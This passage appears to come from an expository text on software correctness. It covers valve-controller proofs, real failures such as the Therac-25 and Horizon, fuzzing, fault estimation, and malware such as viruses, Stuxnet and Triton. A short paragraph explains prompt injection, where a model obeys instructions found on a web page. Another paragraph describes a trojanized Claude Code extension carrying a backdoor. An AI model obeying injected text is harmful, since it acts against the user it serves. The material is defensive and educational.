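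She works backwards from the postcondition. If the code sets the valve to "open", the postcondition becomes "open = shut or p ≤ limit". "Open = shut" is false, so she needs p ≤ limit. The code opens the valve only after testing that, so this branch is correct. If the code sets the valve to "shut", the postcondition becomes "shut = shut or p ≤ limit", which is true whatever p is. This proof covers every value of p and, because the temperature does not appear in the code, all 18 billion billion pairs of readings.

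If a programmer had typed p ≥ limit, the engineer would need to show that p ≤ limit while knowing only that p ≥ limit. She could not do it, and the failure would point to the mistake.

The controller runs this code many times a second and may never stop. To show that the rule holds after every round, she uses an invariant, a condition that is true before the first round and that each round preserves. Here the invariant could be that the stored limit is still 5 and that either the valve is shut or the latest reading is within the limit. An invariant holds after any number of rounds, so a finite proof can show that something never happens. Pérez-Acle's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns methods that must work for every safe program.

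Preconditions matter more when the code does arithmetic. Suppose the controller averages two sensors, p and q, and stores every number in 32 bits:

{p + q < 2^32} a := (p + q) / 2; if a ≤ limit then valve := open else valve := shut {valve = shut or (p + q) / 2 ≤ limit}

The proof fails without the precondition. If both readings are 2^31, their sum is 2^32, which does not fit in 32 bits and wraps round to 0. The average is then 0, and the valve opens at an enormous pressure. Adding the precondition makes the proof succeed, but someone then has to make sure the sensors never send such large numbers.

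For small programs, software can often derive and check the conditions automatically. For larger programs, people write the proof in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, and a comparatively small program called a kernel checks every step.

### Proofs of large programs

The best-known proof of a large program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls the memory and devices that other programs may use. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as an abstract specification allows. It follows, for example, that the kernel never crashes as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

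The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing methods and tools. About 11 of those person-years went on the proof itself, compared with roughly two for designing and writing the kernel. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the work on the proof found another 144.

Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. The main part of CompCert has a proof that the compiled program does what the original specifies. The work took about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years.

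Xuejun Yang and colleagues then tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler had probably made an error. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown errors across the compilers. After about six years of processor time, they had found no incorrect translation in the proven part of CompCert.

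Researchers found errors in the CompCert compiler outside the proof. Some were in the early stages of the compiler, which the proof did not yet cover. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof had relied on a formal description of the processor's instructions that left out the size limit.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in three distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, that had proofs of correctness. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they report 16 errors, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unproven code that connected the proven parts to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proven protocols,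 the rules by which the computers coordinate. Testers can therefore often find more errors by concentrating on the connecting code, specifications and verification tools than by testing the proven code again.

Writing proofs now takes much less effort than it did then. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and had them write both the program and its proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. These tasks were far smaller than an operating-system kernel, but AI has since produced much longer proofs in mathematics.

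In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to Sina, the formal proof has passed Lean's checks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, about 85 times as many as the seL4 proof, and came without a paper. With a proof this long, people rely on a computer to check the steps and can focus on its claims and assumptions.

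### What a proof assumes

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not match what people want. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The altered version used a form of subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so the two primes no longer had to add up exactly to the even number. The primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof passed all six independent kernel checks because it correctly proved the altered statement.

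The valve proof has a subtler gap of this kind, because its postcondition refers to the pressure reading rather than the pressure in the tank. If the sensor sticks, or the pressure rises between the reading and the opening of the valve, the controller can satisfy its specification and still burst the equipment.

A proof about C code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert reduces the risk of mistranslation. In 2013, researchers on the seL4 project instead checked the compiled program against the C code they had already proved correct. The proof must also use the same meaning of C as the compiler. If an engineer assumes that stored numbers have no size limit, she may prove that a signed sum never becomes negative, even though it can overflow on the real machine.

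The proof also depends on the hardware working correctly. If radiation flips a single bit and changes the stored limit from 5 to 69, the invariant no longer holds, and the controller may open the valve at any pressure up to 69. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, the code that starts the machine, and about 600 lines of assembly code (code written directly in the processor's own instructions) were correct.

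Finally, the program that checks the proof, called the kernel, has to be correct. Designers keep it small so that people can inspect it, and they can check the same proof with several independently written kernels. The tools around the kernel also have to prevent anyone from quietly changing the statement or adding an assumption. Sina reports that a Chinese-led project using AI agents to work on Goldbach's conjecture guards against this by fixing the formal statement of each task in advance. The agents may not alter it or add unapproved axioms, and a separate system checks every proof before other agents can build on it.

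## Finding programming errors and judging how many remain

Most programs have never been proved correct, and even a proved program depends on unproved code, tools and assumptions. The engineer should therefore expect the valve controller to contain mistakes. She needs to know how they could cause harm, how to find them, and how many will probably remain when she stops looking.

### From mistake to failure

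Suppose the controller stores pressure in thousandths, so the limit of 5 is stored as 5,000. Before comparing a reading with the limit, it copies the reading into a 16-bit variable, which can hold only −32,768 to 32,767. This is a fault, but it has no effect until the pressure exceeds 32.767. At a pressure of 40 the reading is 40,000, which doesn't fit, and on most machines the variable ends up holding 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.

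The controller's state is now corrupted, but nobody outside can see it. If someone cuts the power at that moment, the valve stays shut and the wrong number does no harm. Otherwise the controller compares −25,536 with 5,000 and opens the valve at eight times the permitted pressure. Only opening the valve counts as a failure. Testers usually check a rule like this with pressures just above the limit, and at those pressures the valve will stay shut every time.

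A similar conversion destroyed a new Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Brent (2019), in *Pitfalls in Computation*, explains that its software copied the horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number had always fitted on the older Ariane 4 but was too large on Ariane 5, and the rocket exploded 37 seconds after liftoff. Brent considers this more a mistake in the specification than in the program, because nobody had updated the specification for the new rocket.

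The valve controller's specification also has a gap, because it refers to the pressure reading, not the pressure in the tank. If a broken sensor sends 0, even code proved to meet the specification will open the valve. Someone has to anticipate sensor failure and add a rule for it, such as keeping the valve shut if two sensors disagree.

Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2013) define faults to include mistakes in requirements and design as well as in code. Wrong specifications may be more dangerous than coding errors. Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents had come from requirements that left something out or mishandled some condition, and few from coding errors.

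### Why some faults seem random

The 16-bit fault causes a failure every time the pressure reaches 40. Software engineers call a fault like this a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom. A Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, seems to come and go, either because it depends on timing or other programs, or because the failure appears long after the state became corrupted. Some Mandelbugs are ageing-related, meaning they become more likely to cause a failure the longer a program runs.

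The Patriot missile system had an ageing-related fault. It counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value for one tenth, which binary numbers cannot represent exactly, so each count added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. Brent notes that the designers expected the system to run for only a few hours in one place. In February 1991, a Patriot system in Dhahran had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, and its clock was off by 0.34 seconds. The system failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Restarting the system would have reset the error to zero.

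Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified 520 faults from the flight software of 18 NASA missions. They counted 319 Bohrbugs (61%), 167 Mandelbugs unrelated to ageing (32%) and 23 ageing-related Mandelbugs (4%). They could not classify the other 11.

The distinction affects what to do after a failure. Grottke and colleagues point out that a retry may succeed after a Mandelbug, because the conditions will probably have changed. Retrying after a Bohrbug produces the same failure. A retry is safe only if the failed attempt did no damage, which the operator may not know.

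In a deterministic program a Mandelbug only seems random, since restoring the state and every hidden input would bring the failure back.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge overdose. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, this happened to six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

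On 21 March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen also showed that 6 units of radiation had been delivered instead of 202. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment.

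Leveson and Turner reconstructed the fault from the manufacturer's description. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, one task looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. The task was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but it checked only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared the flag after adjusting the first magnet. If the operator changed the mode after that and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the task did not detect the change. Meanwhile, another task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the correct prescription, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

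Two engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction and another patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the malfunction depended on how fast she typed. With practice he could produce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer said he still could not reproduce it, but he succeeded after Hager told him to type faster.

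The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. Those treatments were weak evidence of what would happen once an operator became fast enough to make a correction in under eight seconds.

An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. During setup, the machine's software repeatedly ran a routine that added 1 to a one-byte variable. Another task checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. One byte can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the machine fired at full energy with no target in place. Leveson and Turner report that AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed non-zero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

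The earlier Therac-20 also contained the timing fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever new students began using the machine, then stopped blowing for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there found that the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries set off the same fault. The fault had injured nobody on the Therac-20 because separate electrical circuits kept the beam off if the settings were wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL had replaced many of these hardware interlocks with software checks.

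Leveson notes that AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a switch failure that it could not reproduce. It changed the switch and said the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns a few months later, the hospital partly relied on that figure when it decided that the machine could not have caused them.

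### A limit that had always been high enough

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites, many of which became unreachable on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to software that estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The software reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to decide, and Cloudflare sends a new copy to all its machines every few minutes. The file normally held about 60 features. The software reserved memory for 200 and could not accept more.

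That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that built the file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database to look in. It had previously had access to only one, but the new permissions gave it access to a second, so it returned duplicates and the file grew to more than 200 features. The software detected the problem and reported an error, but whoever wrote the next line had treated an error there as impossible, so the program crashed.

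The built-in limit of 200 held throughout, but the program caused damage by how it responded when it reached that limit. An older version of the software, which some customers still used, kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people. Both versions could have kept using the last good file, and engineers eventually restored service by putting an earlier file back.

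Engineers were updating the database in stages, and the file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out, which made the fault seem random for a while. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

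### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was the accounting system that Post Office branches in Britain began using in 1999. When Horizon showed that a branch held less cash than it should, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the system could create false shortfalls. In 2015, for example, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington recorded a transfer of £8,000, but the screen did not clear. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

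A legal rule made such faults hard to expose. Until 2000, English courts accepted computer evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly or that any problem had not affected the evidence. After that, they presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it was not (Harris, 2025). Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters were not computer experts or forensic accountants, so they could not find the faults they suspected. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

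Even if a computer is nearly always right, it may be wrong in a large share of disputed cases. Suppose in a given month the sub-postmaster steals money at 1 branch in 10,000, and a fault creates a false shortfall at another 1 in 10,000. The accounts are right for 99.99% of branches, but half of the sub-postmasters who face a shortfall are innocent. To judge a particular case, a court needs the list of known faults and the records from that branch at that time, and usually only the system's owner has them.

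In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the rule. In the accompanying press release, justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. A year later the law had not changed. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), briefed Parliament on an amendment that would set requirements for admitting computer evidence in court.

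The House of Lords debated a redrafted amendment on 10 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, expected the government to act through court procedure rules instead. He said this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could show that a glitch was to blame without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish said other countries had moved ahead on the issue. He added that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, its accounting software before Horizon, though the government had agreed to pay compensation. The presumption was still in force at that point.

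### Reading, analysing and fuzzing

Having someone other than the programmer read the code is the cheapest way to look for faults. A good reviewer who knows how the equipment works can notice what is missing, such as a rule for a failed sensor. But reviewers get tired, and they tend to read what they expect to see. For example, the line that added 1 to the Therac-25's variable looked like a normal way to make it non-zero.

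Analysers are better at tedious checks. Programmers call this static analysis because it checks the code without running it. An analyser that tracks the range of values each variable can hold would warn that a 32-bit reading might not fit in a 16-bit variable. It could also list every place where a programmer had treated an error as impossible, as one did at Cloudflare. But people who see too many false warnings may start to ignore all warnings, as the Therac-25's operators did with its malfunction messages. Brent advises switching on the compiler's warnings and ignoring one only when sure that it is safe to do so.

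Fuzzing means running the program on a huge number of random or deliberately malformed inputs and checking for crashes or broken rules. Csmith, the tool that found hundreds of errors in C compilers, is a fuzzer. If the engineer sent the controller random 32-bit pressures, nearly all would be far above the limit. Copying them into 16 bits would turn more than half into numbers below 5,000, which would open the valve, so she would probably find the fault on the first or second try.

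Random inputs will almost never trigger a fault that depends on one exact 32-bit number. Modern fuzzers improve the odds by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep any input that reaches a new part, make small changes to it and run the program on the results. If the program compares the number one byte at a time, the fuzzer can find the bytes one after another, with at most 256 possibilities for each.

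A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure. Crashes are easy to recognise, and so is a valve that is open when the reading is above the limit. But the valve check relies on the reading, so it won't reveal a broken sensor. A fuzzer that sends the right keystrokes to a Therac-25 will also miss the timing fault unless it varies the typing speed.

### Do separately written programs fail together?

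Another way to recognise a failure is to compare two programs written separately for the same job. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was doing long calculations about prime numbers and got different answers on Intel's new Pentium processor and an older one. The disagreement exposed a fault that Intel had already found but not made public. Brent explains that the Pentium used a table for division, and five of its 1,066 entries were missing.

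If two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but versions that agree may both be wrong in the same way. John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often this happens in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the experiment with 27 versions that Butler and Finelli cited. Students at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

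Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The programmers had not copied from each other, and those who failed on the same hard case had often made different mistakes. Because students wrote all the versions from one specification, the exact numbers may not apply to software written in industry. Any mistake in the specification would have affected all 27 versions.

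Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, but the versions may have even more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers many models gave to test questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to programs. Still, a team that asks one model for three versions of the valve controller should not assume the versions will fail independently.

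### Estimating what is left

Suppose two reviewers read the controller's code separately. One finds 40 faults and the other 30, and 20 of these are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 20 of the first reviewer's 40, or half. If she also found half of all the faults, and she found 30, the total must be

N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

If two testers search a program independently, the overlap between their results can be used to estimate how many faults remain. Say the first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second tester found half of the first tester's faults, so those 30 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 60. Together the testers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in a first catch and counting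 how many marked fish are in a second.

Chance alone can shift the estimate. With 18 faults on both lists instead of 20, it would be 15 unfound faults, and with 22 it would be about seven.

The method also assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every reported fault is real, and that all faults are equally easy for a given reviewer to find. The last assumption is nearly always false. Suppose 16 of the faults are so obvious that anyone would find them. Without these, the first reviewer has found 24 faults and the second 14, with four in common, so the estimate is 24 × 14 / 4 = 84 less obvious faults. Adding back the 16 obvious ones gives a total of 100, so 50 remain instead of ten, although the two lists are the same. Ten is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess. The calculation also leaves out faults that neither reviewer could have recognised, such as the missing rule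 for a failed sensor.

A team can estimate how many faults its reviewers have missed by planting some of its own. If it plants 20, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 45 real ones, they seem to have found three quarters of all faults. This suggests the program had 60 real faults, of which 15 remain. But planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, so this estimate is likely to be too low.

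Even an exact count of the remaining faults would not show how often the program will fail. The five missing entries in the Pentium's table were a single fault. Intel said that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, while IBM's researchers said it could happen every 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000, largely because the two companies assumed different calculations. The engineer should therefore put more effort into checking whether any of the last ten faults could open the valve than into counting them.

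### AI as a finder and writer of faults

AI systems have begun to find faults that people missed for decades. In November 2024 Google reported that fuzzing programs written with AI had found 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and had probably been there for about 20 years. People had fuzzed OpenSSL heavily, but Google thought that the existing human-written fuzzing programs could not have found it.

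In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many applications use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without revealing the problem. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table showing which slice each small block belongs to. It uses 65,535 to mark a block not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per picture, but a specially made one can have 65,536. FFmpeg then can't distinguish a block in slice 65,535 from an unassigned one, and may write data outside the memory meant for it.

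Running a faulty line therefore exposes the fault only if the values are ones that corrupt the state, and a model that reads the code can work out those values. However, these reports describe successes and do not show what share of the remaining faults the models would find. A long list of newly found flaws may even justify raising the estimate of how many are left.

AI also writes a growing share of new code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The number of faults in such code is harder to establish. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks that could be solved safely or unsafely. The models introduced a security flaw in 45% of cases. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 proposed changes to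 open-source projects. It found an average of 10.8 issues per change written with AI and 6.5 per change written by people.

Both companies profit from concern about faulty code, and many of CodeRabbit's "issues" concerned style or readability. The models have improved a great deal since then. But the total number of faults depends on the amount of code as well as its quality. If a model makes half as many mistakes per line as a person and a team uses it to write ten times as many lines, the team has five times as many faults to find.

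Teams also increasingly use models to review that code. Two reviews by the same model are likely to find the same faults and miss the same ones. A large overlap makes the two-reviewer formula give an estimate of almost no remaining faults, even if both reviews missed some. If the lists contain 40 and 38 faults with 37 in common, the formula gives a total of 41, which is the number already found. A model from another developer, or a person who knows the equipment, would be a more independent second reviewer. For the valve controller, a person who knows the equipment should also read the specification, because it lacks a rule for a failed sensor, and a model that checks the code only against the specification is unlikely to report the omission.

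## Guarding against malicious code that changes a program

Programming errors are accidents, but somebody could also change the valve controller on purpose, after the engineer has read its code, tested it and proved that it never opens the valve at too high a pressure.

### Programs are stored as data

The controller's instructions are numbers in its memory, like the pressure limit and the latest readings. Anything that can write to the memory holding the instructions can replace them. Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs. They differ only in how the computer interprets them. Compilers and software updates depend on this, since both write files of numbers that a machine later runs.

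On the processors in most PCs, malicious code can reverse a comparison by changing one bit, because the instructions "jump if greater" and "jump if not greater" differ only in that bit.

The altered controller is still deterministic, so it will pass any check that the same inputs produce the same outputs. But the engineer's 46,050 passed tests, her proof and her list of known faults all apply to the original program, so she also needs evidence that the program running today is the one she studied.

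Malicious code comes in several kinds. Cohen defines a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly in a changed form. In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, Spinellis (2003) describes a worm as a program that runs independently and spreads through a network by exploiting security weaknesses. A Trojan horse uses its user's access rights to do something the user does not intend. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, added deliberately, that only a chosen input triggers, such as a password that always works.

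A piece of malicious code can belong to more than one kind. In October 2026 somebody placed an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a program for writing software. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), the altered version was the real extension with 66 lines added at the start. Those lines were meant to let an outsider log in to the user's computer, so the extension was a Trojan horse that installed a backdoor. At most 5,000 users installed it before Cursor removed it.

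### When input acts as instructions

An attacker without permission to change a program may still control it through its ordinary inputs. Suppose the valve controller reserves memory for ten recent readings and stores the pressure limit immediately after them. If a fault lets it store an eleventh reading, that reading replaces the limit. Whoever supplies that reading then controls when the valve opens, even though the program's instructions haven't changed.

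Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a general account of such attacks. A program's designers have in mind an intended machine, and the program imitates it on a real computer, which has many more possible states. A fault in the program or the hardware can put the computer into a "weird state", which matches no state of the intended machine. The program keeps running its usual steps, but they now have effects that nobody designed. Each further input selects one of these steps, so a series of inputs works like a program. Dullien calls the resulting computer a weird machine.

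How much an attacker gains from a fault depends partly on how the program arranges its data. Dullien compares two versions of a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password. Someone who sends 1,000 guesses should have about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of getting a particular secret. Dullien assumes the attacker can also flip any one bit of the server's memory, apart from a few protected cells, at any moment.

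The first version of the server keeps its passwords and secrets in a plain table. The second is faster because each entry also stores the location of the next one. In the faster version, a single flipped bit can send the program to the wrong location, where it treats one kind of stored number as another and reveals the secret. For the plain table, Dullien proved that flipping a bit helps the attacker no more than sending about 10,000 extra messages, so the attacker with 1,000 guesses has at most about a 1 in 390,000 chance of getting the secret.

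Both versions behave identically when nothing goes wrong, so ordinary tests would not show which is safer. Proofs like this are difficult for large programs, and Dullien notes that even experts have often wrongly judged a fault to be harmless. He recommends defences that detect many kinds of corrupted state and stop the program quickly, rather than ones that block one method of attack. The valve controller should shut the valve when it stops.

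Language models can take instructions from data even without a fault of this kind. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages it reads as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence on a web page as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Cohen's experiments

Cohen had the idea for his first virus on 3 November 1983, while preparing for a weekly seminar on computer security. Len Adleman suggested the name "virus". The virus was for a shared computer running Unix and took eight hours to write. Cohen hid it in a new program that displayed Unix structures as diagrams, and offered the program to other users on the system's bulletin board.

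The administrators allowed five trials. Cohen kept control of each infection and did no damage. In every trial the virus gave him all rights on the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. Even people who knew about the experiment ran infected programs. Each infection took less than half a second, so users did not notice the delay. The administrators then banned further security experiments, including some that might have helped them trace viruses.

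The virus did not need to break any access rule, because a program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it. If one user's program is infected and a second user runs it, the virus can modify the second user's programs too. It gains full control when a user with full rights runs an infected program.

In 1984 Cohen tested a virus on a computer that enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules, which protect military secrets by barring users from reading information above their own security level or writing to a lower one. The virus, written by someone who had never used that type of computer, spread from a lower level to a higher one. The computer had enforced its rules correctly, but they only stop information from moving down, so a virus can still move up.

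Cohen identified three conditions that together let a virus spread widely: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can run it as a program. A general-purpose computer would be much less useful without these conditions. The valve controller can do without all three while operating, because it needs to accept only readings, not new programs.

### Why no detector is always right

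No detector can always finish and correctly determine whether any given program is a virus. Cohen described a program that runs such a detector on itself and does the opposite of the result. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector classifies it as not a virus, the program infects others. The detector is wrong in both cases, by the same reasoning that shows the halting problem is undecidable.

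A different detector might still classify Cohen's program correctly. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, described a single virus that no detector can identify without error, even when analysts have a copy and understand it completely. Before it spreads, each copy runs a routine that the previous copy selected at random. For any proposed detector, there is a possible copy that uses that detector as its routine and spreads only if the detector fails to recognise it.

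These proofs set no limit on the detector's running time. Spinellis showed that even an easier task, recognising a known virus of limited length, can take too long. His virus carries a logical formula with N variables, each true or false. Every new copy tests one more combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. To decide whether a file marked "true" could descend from the original virus, a detector has to work out whether any of the 2^N combinations makes the formula true.

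The formula "(x or y) and not x" is easy to make true, by setting x to false and y to true. With 60 variables there are about 10^18 combinations, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 36 years. Much quicker methods exist for many formulas, but nobody knows one that is quick for all. Spinellis's task is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that people have long found hard.

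These results matter less to someone choosing a virus scanner than they seem to. Chess and White point out that no customer would complain if a scanner flagged Cohen's contradictory program, even though the alarm would be technically false. A scanner for Spinellis's virus could similarly flag every file that contains the formula-testing routine, whatever the file's mark. It would be quick and would be wrong only about files that hardly anyone has. The theorems do justify dismissing any product that claims to detect every possible virus without error.

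### A million files and a hundred malicious ones

False alarms on ordinary files are a bigger problem. Suppose a company has a million files, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner detects 99% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch 99 of the 100 malicious files, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

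99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

so somebody who investigates an alarm will usually find nothing wrong. The same scanner is far more convincing on a computer where a break-in has already infected one file in ten. Among a million such files it would correctly flag 99,000 and wrongly flag 900, so about 99% of its alarms would be real.

Viruses are hard to detect partly because scanners often look for short patterns of bytes. Spinellis gives the example of an 18-gigabyte disk full of music, which will probably contain any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so if the bytes were random, each would appear about four times by chance. A longer pattern causes fewer false alarms, but viruses that rewrite themselves with each copy may leave only short patterns unchanged.

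Running a deterministic scanner twice on the same file adds no evidence, because the verdict will be the same. But staff need to clear each harmless file only once, as long as they can recognise it later. A second scanner that works differently can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would also flag about 98 of the malicious files and only one of the harmless ones. In practice, the two scanners may misclassify the same files.

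A scanner also gives an attacker another program to alter, often one that runs with full rights. In November 2026, an attacker uploaded false updates for cPGuard, a security program for web servers. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 servers installed a false update in a little over an hour. The update collected passwords and other secrets and left a backdoor.

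The valve controller is easier to check than the company's million files because it should run one known program. The engineer only has to detect any difference from the version she approved, rather than recognise every malicious program.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Getting an accurate copy of the running program to compare can be difficult. Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers found in 2010, altered industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. One part of it interfered with valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, and another part changed their speed. Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, reported in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the first part recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators in a loop.

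Stuxnet also altered the software that engineers used to inspect the controllers. An engineer who asked for a copy of a controller's code would see it without the malicious instructions. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, though it is uncertain how many of them Stuxnet had damaged.

If something similar happened to the valve controller, the engineer's logs would show safe pressures and her copy of the code would match the approved one. She would do better to read the code through a separate device and compare the controller's readings with those from a pressure gauge not connected to it.

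Many plants have separate safety controllers that shut equipment down if the ordinary controls let conditions become dangerous. In 2017 attackers reached these too, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, with malicious code known as Triton that could reprogram them. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that the attack was discovered because some of the controllers shut the plant down after a check showed that the copies of the program on their redundant processors did not match. FireEye thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

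The safety controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming over the network, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A second controller protects the valve only if an attacker who has altered the first cannot alter the second in the same way.

### What hashes and signatures miss

Engineers use a cryptographic hash function to compare two copies of a program without examining every instruction. The function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If an engineer records the hash of the approved controller and later gets the same hash from the file, the file has almost certainly not changed.

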